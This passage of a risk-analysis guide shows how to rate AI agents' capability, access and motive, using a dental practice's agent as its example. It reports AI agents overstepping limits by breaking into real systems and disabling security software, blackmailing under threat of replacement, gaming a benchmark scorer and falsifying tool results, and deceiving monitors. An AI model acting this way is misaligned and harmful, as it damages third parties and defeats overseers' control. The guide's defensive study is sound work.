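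AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

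New tools can change a rating just as quickly. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A practice manager might connect one to the scheduling agent in an afternoon, without thinking of it as a security decision.

In its guide, NIST tells organisations to decide how long an assessment remains valid and what would make it out of date, and notes that some assessments may be relevant only until the next release of a product. To apply this rule to an AI system, the analyst should record the exact model version and the list of tools, and treat the rating as expired when either changes. The rating also needs a fixed review date, because a supplier may update the model without telling its customers.

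### Open-weight models and what attackers can use

The company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and suspend accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once somebody has downloaded it. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. An analyst who rates outside attackers should therefore know how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

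In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the estimate uses scores on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

Other estimates are similar. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, depending on the kind of task. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short, narrow tasks as a closed model from February. On long attacks against simulated networks, the tasks that most resemble a real break-in, it did about as well as a closed model from the previous November.

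AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed about the same while open-weight models had become more skilled. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available for download in November and matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

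OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If downloadable models remain six to seven months behind, people will be able to download one of similar skill by about June 2027. An analysis that the practice intends to use throughout 2027 should therefore include an attacker with such a model, even if no attacker has one when the analyst writes the entry.

Open-weight models can already help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, which gives an attacker an advantage even over users who install every update the day it arrives.

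### The evidence behind a capability rating

The best evidence is a test of the whole AI system, with its real instructions, tools and permissions, on a copy of the organisation's network. Most dental practices cannot arrange this, but they can ask the supplier which model the system uses and look for an independent test of that version. A developer's own test is the next best evidence, and a news report of an impressive demonstration is the weakest. The analyst should record the test conditions with the result, as in this entry for Zero Energy.

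| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Date of test | 10–13 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Target | Simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness |
| Result | 12 successes in 12 runs |
| Median time and cost | 15.4 hours, $168 |
| Still unknown | Whether the supplier uses this version, and with which tools and safeguards |

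The entry for safeguards matters because AISI switches them off to measure a model's underlying skill, so its scores can overstate what the public version will do for an attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, five attempts would give a 36 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI might notice and restrict the account.

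Refusals also offer less protection when nobody has asked for an attack. The dental practice's agent received an ordinary request to fill appointments, which a filter for malicious requests would not have flagged.

Easy conditions can inflate a score too. In AISI's spring 2026 ranges, the model started with a foothold inside a small, undefended network. Real attackers often do much of their work to get that foothold, though an AI agent that an organisation has installed already has one. Old tests can also overstate a model's ability to exploit new software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit software flaws, but noze reports that it scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. An analyst concerned about newly discovered flaws should use the lower figure.

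Models may also pass a test by breaking its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which models had to find hidden strings of text in a simulated environment. All five models tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly forbade. A high score may therefore not reflect the skill the task was designed to measure. For a risk analysis, though, a successful workaround is still a capability, because an attack on a real network doesn't have to follow a test's rules.

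Scores can also be too low, because testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may use. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. An attacker who can pay for more tokens than the testers allowed could complete longer tasks with the same model.

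Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of runs may look unreliable, but ten independent runs would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Repetition helps an attacker most when failures go unnoticed, because a defender who sees the first attempt may close the route before the second.

The test environment can also limit what a model shows. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 2026) announced tighter controls on internet access during evaluations. The same model running as an agent in an ordinary office may have fewer restrictions than it had in the test.

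Results obtained without safeguards are a fair guide to what an attacker can do with an open-weight model, but may exaggerate what an attacker can do with a public account on a closed model. For an organisation's own agent, they show what the model could do if it began to work around obstacles, but not how often it would do so.

### Listing granted access

Intel classifies access as either internal or external, which is too coarse for an AI agent because the agent's operator can list its permissions one by one. NIST's taxonomy is only a little more detailed, with separate entries for insiders, trusted insiders and privileged insiders.

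Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, provide a useful starting point, although they wrote about attackers who target AI systems. They break a system into components, including the data it reads, the descriptions of its tools, the results that the tools return and the actions it requests. An analyst can use the same components to find out what the system itself can reach. The list of granted access should cover five things:

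1. Accounts. List every account the system can log in to, what the account is allowed to do and who else uses it. If the agent shares the receptionist's account, the logs won't show which of them did something.
2. Data. Write down what the system can read, change and delete, including its own stored memory.
3. Tools. Record what each tool can do, rather than what the operator installed it for. A tool that searches the calendar does one thing. A tool that runs any command gives the agent everything that its account is allowed to do on that computer.
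4. Network routes. List the machines and outside addresses the system can contact, and whether it can only read from them or also send.
5. Other AI agents. Record which agents it can instruct, whose output it reads, and which files or memory it shares with them.

Some data need finer ratings than "can read" and "cannot read". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish between reading all of something, reading part of it, inferring its contents and observing only when somebody uses it. The practice's agent may not have permission to open treatment notes, but if it can see that a patient has a two-hour appointment with the oral surgeon, followed by a check on the stitches, it can infer much of what the notes contain.

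Connections between agents are easy to miss because they may not involve a password. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that one agent's output can become another's context. Suppose the practice also has a billing agent that reads the comments in the calendar. The scheduling agent writes those comments, so it can influence the bills without access to the billing system.

### Finding effective access

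Granted access is what the operator meant to allow. Effective access also includes everything the system can reach through configuration mistakes and weaknesses it finds. An analyst can't determine effective access from the settings page, which shows only the permissions somebody chose.

To find out what the agent can reach, the analyst can log in with the agent's own account and look around. An administrator's account would show more than the agent can reach, and the supplier's description is probably incomplete. The search should cover shared folders, saved passwords, old accounts that still work and programs with missing updates. The analyst may also find places the agent has already visited in the logs of its past work. If the practice can afford it, a specialist can also give a copy of the agent some blocked tasks on a separate computer and record where it goes.

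| Kind of access | Granted to the scheduling agent | Also within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Its own scheduling account | An old office account, through a password in a forgotten file |
| Data | Appointments, patients' names and email addresses | Anything the old account can open |
| Tools | Calendar search, document search, an email tool that blocks mass mailings | The old account's email, which has no such limit |
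| Network routes | The practice's mail server and the AI supplier | Any email address in the world |
| Other AI agents | None | The billing agent, through comments in the calendar |

Written instructions don't reduce effective access. Telling an agent to leave the old account alone may change what it does, but the password still works. This distinction mattered in an AISI test that began on 25 July 2026. As OpenAI describes it, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. The prompt identified the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

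AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The boundary in the prompt was only an instruction, and the agents had a working route to the internet, so real systems were within their effective access from the beginning.

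An agent's effective access can grow when other agents leave credentials behind. CyberScoop reported that, in outside testing, GPT-5.6 Sol reused another agent's leftover access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. Like a password, a token works for any agent that finds it. An operator who checks each agent separately could miss this route.

### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, shows how agents can extend their own access during routine work. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and assigned AI agents to research internal documents, store backup files and write social media posts. The agents ran on publicly available models from leading developers, which Irregular doesn't name.

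None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking or security. They described the job and urged the agents to do it well. One agent was told that its tasks were urgent and that it should not accept errors. Another was told to instruct its assistants to work creatively around obstacles and not to take no for an answer. Irregular considers such wording common practice because it helps agents finish their work. That is plausible, but these instructions are among the more forceful a company might write, and calmer instructions might produce different behaviour.

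| Job | Who made the request | What blocked the agents | What they did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document research | A user who wanted a fact from a restricted report | The document system allowed only administrators to open it | Found a flaw in the document system and used it to pass as an administrator | No figure |
| Backup storage | An attacker with access to the company's chat | Security software stopped a malicious download | Used an administrator's password from an unrelated file to switch off the software | One detailed case, with refusal more likely |
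| Social media posts | A malicious user who wanted a password published | A filter stopped posts containing passwords | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it | Some runs, with refusal in most |

In the first scenario, nobody asked the agents to break into anything, so the AI system is the threat agent. In the other two, a hostile person made the request, and without that person there would have been no malware to download or password to publish, so the AI system is the path. Irregular's title nevertheless calls the agents "threat actors". The three scenarios are equally useful for rating access, because each time the agents chose their own way past a barrier that the operator expected to stop them.

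Irregular names four factors that seemed to contribute. The first is the freedom to take general actions, such as writing and running any code. The second, which Irregular calls a "sense of agency", comes from instructions that encourage initiative and stress how important the task is. The third is obstacles and cues in the environment. An error message or a notice about security flaws, for example, can lead an agent to focus on getting round the barrier. The fourth is feedback between agents. In the document scenario, the lead agent refused to accept failure from its assistant, and its messages grew more extreme until it demanded that the assistant exploit every weakness it could find.

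Irregular says the list is incomplete and that not every case involved all four factors. It reports no comparison that removed only one factor, so an analyst can use the factors as a checklist but can't say how much each one adds to the risk.

A more serious limit is that Irregular doesn't report how many runs it carried out, how many ended in a break-in, or whether some models behaved worse than others. The experiments show that ordinary business agents can do these things, but not how often they do.

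MegaCorp fell short of conventional security standards, though Irregular argues that it had done everything right by them. Somebody had left an administrator's password in a file that the backup agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. The document system's published code also contained a secret key. But real companies make such mistakes too, and an inventory of granted access would have included neither the password nor the key.

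Irregular cites two cases from outside its laboratory. According to a user's Reddit post, a password prompt prevented a coding agent from stopping a web server in February 2026, and the agent found another way to get full control of the computer. In the other case, a model collected access tokens from its surroundings, including one that it had identified as belonging to a different user.

### Harm that requires no special skill

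An agent can also do harm without getting past any barrier. Suppose the practice gives its scheduling agent internet access to look up patients' new phone numbers. One patient misses two appointments and doesn't answer emails, so the agent reports the patient missing through a public form on a police website.

Sending the report doesn't require hacking skill, and the police want the public to use the form. A false report could still waste officers' time and frighten the patient's family, so an analyst who looked only for expert capability would give this event too low a priority. The agent can send information to outside websites as well as read them, so "internet access" is too vague for an inventory. The practice should record whether its agent can submit forms, post messages or make purchases.

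### Rating capability and access together

In Irregular's document scenario, the company gave the agent an ordinary user's login. The agent was refused access to a restricted report but read it anyway. A less skilled agent with the same login would have stopped when refused, and its effective access would have equalled its granted access. The difference in effective access came from capability.

Access can also increase capability. The same agent found the flaw by using its internet connection to read the document system's code. In AISI's July test, an internet connection let agents download tools. An analyst who rates capability and access without comparing them will probably underestimate both.

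An analyst can work out the capability and access ratings in rounds. The analyst starts with a list of the access the system has been granted, then adds anything a system with the rated skill could reach from there, including tools and passwords that would make it more capable. The analyst repeats this step with the longer list until a round adds nothing.

For the dental practice, the first round starts with the calendar, the documents and the email tool. An agent that can search documents can find the old password, so the analyst adds the old account to the list. In the second round, the analyst logs in to that account and finds that it can send unlimited email and open a shared drive containing last year's patient records. The third round adds nothing, because the drive contains no passwords and gives no access to other systems. The agent was granted access to appointments and email addresses,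 but its effective access includes a year of medical records.

Each entry on the list of what the agent can effectively access should include evidence, such as a password that the analyst has tried or a known flaw in a program that the practice hasn't updated. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can also find flaws that nobody knew about, but the analyst should record that possibility as an uncertainty about the whole rating, not as access to particular files. Otherwise, an analyst could argue that a capable agent has effective access to everything, and the list would be the same for every system and no help in deciding what to fix.

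The capability rating on NIST's scale already includes opportunities, so rating access separately risks double counting. If the analyst raises the agent's capability because it can reach the old account, and then raises the risk again under access, the analyst has counted the same password twice. It is simpler to keep expertise and resources under capability and put all opportunities under access. The entry for the practice's agent might then read as follows.

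| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and tools | Version named by the supplier; calendar, document search, email |
| Expertise | High for searching files and writing messages |
| Resources | Very low; one copy, no money to spend |
| Granted access | Appointments, names, email addresses |
| Effective access | Also the old office account and last year's patient records |
| Evidence | Analyst logged in with the password on 4 December 2026 |
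| Rate again | After any change to the model, tools or accounts, and by March 2027 |

If the practice deletes the forgotten file and closes the old account, the agent's effective access shrinks at once, but its skill stays the same. The analyst should then repeat the rounds instead of just crossing out one line, because the agent may have another route to the shared drive.

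## Gathering evidence on why AI systems take harmful actions

The dental practice knows from the capability and access ratings that its scheduling agent could reach patient records through an old office account, but not why the agent used that account. The agent may have been trying to fill appointments and treated the blocked email as an obstacle. It may have mistaken the old account for one it was allowed to use. It may have followed a hidden instruction in an email, or it may have been working against the practice. The log could look much the same in all four cases, but each would need a different remedy.

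A workable definition of "motive" for software is the goal or circumstance that the harmful action depended on. If an agent uses an old account without permission to send a message, but stops using it once it has a permitted way to send the message, it was using the account to get the message out. An analyst can test for this kind of motive and decide later whether it counts as intent.

### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

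An agent's actions are the strongest evidence of why it caused harm. A log shows which files the agent opened, which accounts it used, and what it left alone. An agent that takes one password and sends one message looks different from one that copies everything it finds. However, several motives can produce the same action, and a capable agent may be able to alter the log.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a motive that the actions don't. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used it to catalogue cheating in its own tests and found that the models cheated while aware that users didn't want them to. But a model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes what drove the action. The model may leave something out, or choose an action and then write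 a justification for it.

An analyst can also stop a copy of the agent partway through a task and ask what it is doing. The answer depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from asking directly whether the model was on the real internet.

Researchers can test a suspected cause without relying on the model's own account by running the same task with and without that cause. They can also reload the record of an incident up to a chosen point, change one detail and let the model continue, repeating this many times. If the harmful step disappears when they remove a detail, the step depended on that detail. However, invented conditions may not match real ones, and a reloaded record still contains the earlier steps that were leading towards the harm. Both approaches also require a copy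 of the exact model, which outsiders often can't get.

Developers can also use tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. The translations sometimes contain fabricated content, and a customer such as the practice has no access to the tools.

Anthropic says it trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. An analyst should still give more weight to comparisons of a model's behavior under different conditions, where available. In 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a conclusion about motive because it had relied on what its models wrote.

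### Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to reach its goal. The models it tested are now old, but the study's design is a good example of how to separate motives by varying conditions.

The study covered 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each played "Alex", an AI system that read all the email at an invented company and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a supposed rival company asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

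The researchers then varied two possible motives. To create a goal conflict, they gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and had the company move in a different direction. To create a threat, they added emails announcing that a new model would replace Alex later that day. In the versions without a threat, the emails made clear that Alex would stay.

| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail with threat only | Espionage with goal conflict only |
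|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | About 0% | 44% |

Each rate comes from 100 runs. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. The models therefore weren't harming people at random or whenever they had the chance.

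GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80 percent of runs when it faced both a goal conflict and the threat of replacement, but almost never when it faced the threat alone, so its behaviour depended on the goal conflict. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail under the threat alone, even though the emails said that its replacement had the same goals. Anthropic does not conclude that the cause was self-preservation, although the behaviour looks like it. In some runs the models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while in others they wrote that the company would suffer without them or expressed doubt about what the emails said about the new model.

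Honest error is a poor explanation for these results. The models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Claude Opus 4 also often broke explicit rules. When the researchers told it directly not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent and espionage from 96 to 75 percent.

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

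An obvious criticism is that the office scenario is unrealistic, and Anthropic concedes much of this. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. They suggested that persuasion had already failed and that the chief executive could not be reached, so the model could only do harm or fail. They also placed the affair and the replacement close together in a small set of emails, which may have encouraged the model to think it was supposed to use the affair.

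In reply, the researchers pointed out that they had tuned the prompts on two Claude models, yet most of the other models also resorted to blackmail. They considered the exact scenarios unlikely but expected similar ones to become more likely as companies used more agents. To test whether the artificial setting was causing the behaviour, they ran Claude Opus 4 another 500 times and asked it to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. More realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail.

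That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model's own judgement, not the researchers, determined which runs counted as "real". The model made that judgement in the same text that led to its decision, and something else in that text could have produced both the judgement and the blackmail.

In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. During 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations while undergoing tests. Investigators didn't find that any of the models had acted to avoid being replaced. In most of these incidents, as in the study, the model couldn't finish its task by permitted means. The researchers had arranged this deliberately in 2025, but in 2026 it happened by accident, because of faulty tasks and broken equipment. An analyst applying the study to an ordinary office should therefore ask what the agent does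 when its task is impossible, even if nobody has threatened to replace it.

The blackmail rates themselves shouldn't go into a current risk analysis because they describe particular models in particular scenarios, and they varied widely even within those tests. Claude Opus 4's rate of espionage ranged from 2 to 84 percent across eight assigned goals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

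OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

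Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their work over the following days went into misleading this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face's private data for clues about how it worked. OpenAI hadn't set up the check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

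Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour of recruitment.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
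| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents have several labels, so the top two rows hardly differ. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The agents' actions also suggest that the scorer was the more common main motive. For more than a day before the attack, most message board activity was aimed at fooling the scorer.

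A wish for a high score doesn't explain why some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to obtain information that could only help others. This behavior is also some evidence against self-preservation as a general motive, although ending a run is different from being replaced, and the 2025 study tested different models.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

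The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Their purpose was to deceive the scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. Exceptions included an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a routine diagnostic.

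### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

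OpenAI had deactivated the research model, which ruled out the most useful experiment. That experiment would have been to tell copies of the agents that nobody would check how they got the flag, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. The finding about motive therefore rests on the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. An analyst can rely on the broad finding that the agents were after the scorer, but not on the exact percentages.

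Some security specialists consider motive a distraction. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face incident was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* extends the argument to Anthropic's incidents. Better isolation would have stopped the agents whatever their motive. But a business agent usually needs email, files and the internet to do its job, so the operator can't isolate it completely and has to know how it behaves when something blocks it.

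### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Unlike METR's investigators, Anthropic could rerun most of the models involved. But it was judging its own products, and it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the same incidents independently.

Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into an invented target and retrieve a flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in bounds. The models ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

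| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Nearly always described the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Recognised the company as real but assumed the exercise covered it |
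| Unreleased research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system | Ran tests, wrongly concluded that the internet was a copy, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through PyPI, the public store for Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | Usually put them down to a simulation, and otherwise rarely considered whether they were real |

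In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of these cases. It called them closer to operational failures and said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

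Anthropic changed its view after a fuller assessment that included a closer reading of the models' reasoning, reruns from different points in the incidents and an examination of the models' internal activity. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise the signs but rarely did so while pursuing the task. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since the fresh copies hadn't read the instruction that said there was no internet access, but that doesn't fully explain why the model tended to treat signs of a real network as further evidence of a simulation.

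Reruns with altered evidence support the same conclusion. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, researchers added stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then wrote that it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but still took the next step outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

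Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence, and its attack depended on whether it appeared to have permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real. Without changes, it went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69 percent of reruns. A registration record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was read-only. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

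Luck may explain why the research model stopped by itself, which made it seem the best behaved. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. They then changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. With that option, it stopped in every run within four turns of finding its target gone.

### Recklessness without concealment

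Anthropic called the models reckless because they kept trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. They either explained away the warning signs or never checked whether they had permission. Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times.

"No concealment" refers to how the models treated the people running the test. Mythos 5 did deceive outsiders, since a malicious package works only if somebody installs it without knowing what it contains. Small signs also suggest that it wasn't fully candid. When researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of answers, and in 27 percent when they told it that the operators wouldn't read the reply. Researchers also found possible signs of unstated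 doubts in its internal activity, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

Written reasoning can mislead an investigator even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its automated monitors, which flagged about 1 percent of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which kept the monitor from flagging more. An analyst should therefore read the log of actions and write down what they infer from it before reading the model's explanation.

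The assessment leaves out the AISI test of July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in that test.

Newer Claude models took harmful actions less often, but their rates were still high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.

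This reverses the pattern from 2025, when Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more after writing that its situation was real. The different settings probably explain the reversal. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, whereas a model in a hacking exercise may conclude that a simulated target is there to be attacked. An analyst therefore can't assume that tests always understate or always overstate how often a model misbehaves.

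Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38 percent of runs. This result supports the finding that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a score, and suggests that rewarding cheating during training can make such attacks more likely.

### Sorting the evidence

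An analyst can sort what all this evidence shows into four kinds of motive.

| Motive | What it means | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | The plan works by hurting or threatening somebody | The plan would fail if nobody were hurt or afraid | Blackmail in the 2025 study |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Harm is a by-product, and the system had warning signs or failed to check | The system continues past warnings but stops when it has a clear prohibition or a way to give up | Mythos 5 and the PyPI package |
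| Honest error | The system had no good reason to expect harm | A fresh copy reads the same evidence the same way, and the system stops when somebody corrects it | The practice's agent writes to the wrong one of two patients with the same name |
| Redirection by an outsider | Somebody else's instruction produced the harmful step | The step disappears when the analyst removes the instruction | A hidden line in an email makes the agent forward records |

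The only example of malice comes from a fictional company. Google DeepMind's review of about a million agent runs reportedly found overeagerness more often than malice, which fits the real incidents described here. But an AI system hiding a harmful aim would try to limit the evidence of it, so an analyst should record "no evidence of malice" rather than "no malice".

Opus 4.7's behaviour falls between honest error and recklessness. The model assumed it had permission and held back when something indicated otherwise, but it almost never questioned the assumption. When researchers asked who had authorised access to a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. "Reckless" is the better label because the model could have reached that answer before it downloaded the data.

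The Hugging Face attack also belongs under reckless pursuit of a task, because a public copy of the scorer's code would have served the agents just as well. The label somewhat understates their conduct, since they had written that they were out of bounds. METR (2026) describes incidents on two scales that capture what the label leaves out. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection. The Hugging Face agents rate high on overreach. Their deceptiveness rating depends on whether the analyst counts attempts to fool an automated scorer, so the entry should name who or what they were trying to deceive.

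Redirection can be hard to recognise when several parties send instructions. A quarter of the Hugging Face agents in the table had an assignment from another agent, but those agents belonged to the same operator, and no outsider had started the attack. In the 2025 espionage scenario, an outsider asked for the blueprints, but the request alone produced only one leak in the control runs, so the goal conflict was also part of the cause. An entry can list both motives if removing either one makes the harmful step much rarer.

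The dental practice could classify its own agent's behaviour with a small experiment. Suppose the supplier runs a copy of the agent 20 times in each of four conditions, with the email tool blocking the message every time. The agent uses the old account in 12 runs when nothing else is changed and in 11 when all outside emails are removed from the inbox, which makes redirection unlikely. It does so in 3 runs when told that other accounts are off limits, and in 1 when given a button for reporting that a slot can't be filled. The analyst should enter "reckless pursuit of a task", together with the model version and the number of runs. The experiment doesn't test for malice, because the agent had nothing to gain from harming the practice in any of the four conditions.

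## Deciding what to record as intent

The dental practice classified its scheduling agent's use of the old account as reckless pursuit of a task. NIST's intent scale has no level for that motive. The analyst can list the agent as a source of accidents with no intent, record the operator's intent, or record a goal inferred from the agent's behaviour.

### What each choice gets right and wrong

Recording an event as an accident avoids any claim about what the software is trying to do. This suits an agent that emails the wrong one of two patients with the same name, and it fits the definition in NIST's glossary under which only a person can be malicious. But an agent with an appointment to fill, unlike a broken disk, may look for another route after the practice closes the account it was using, and an analyst who has recorded an accident has no reason to expect this.

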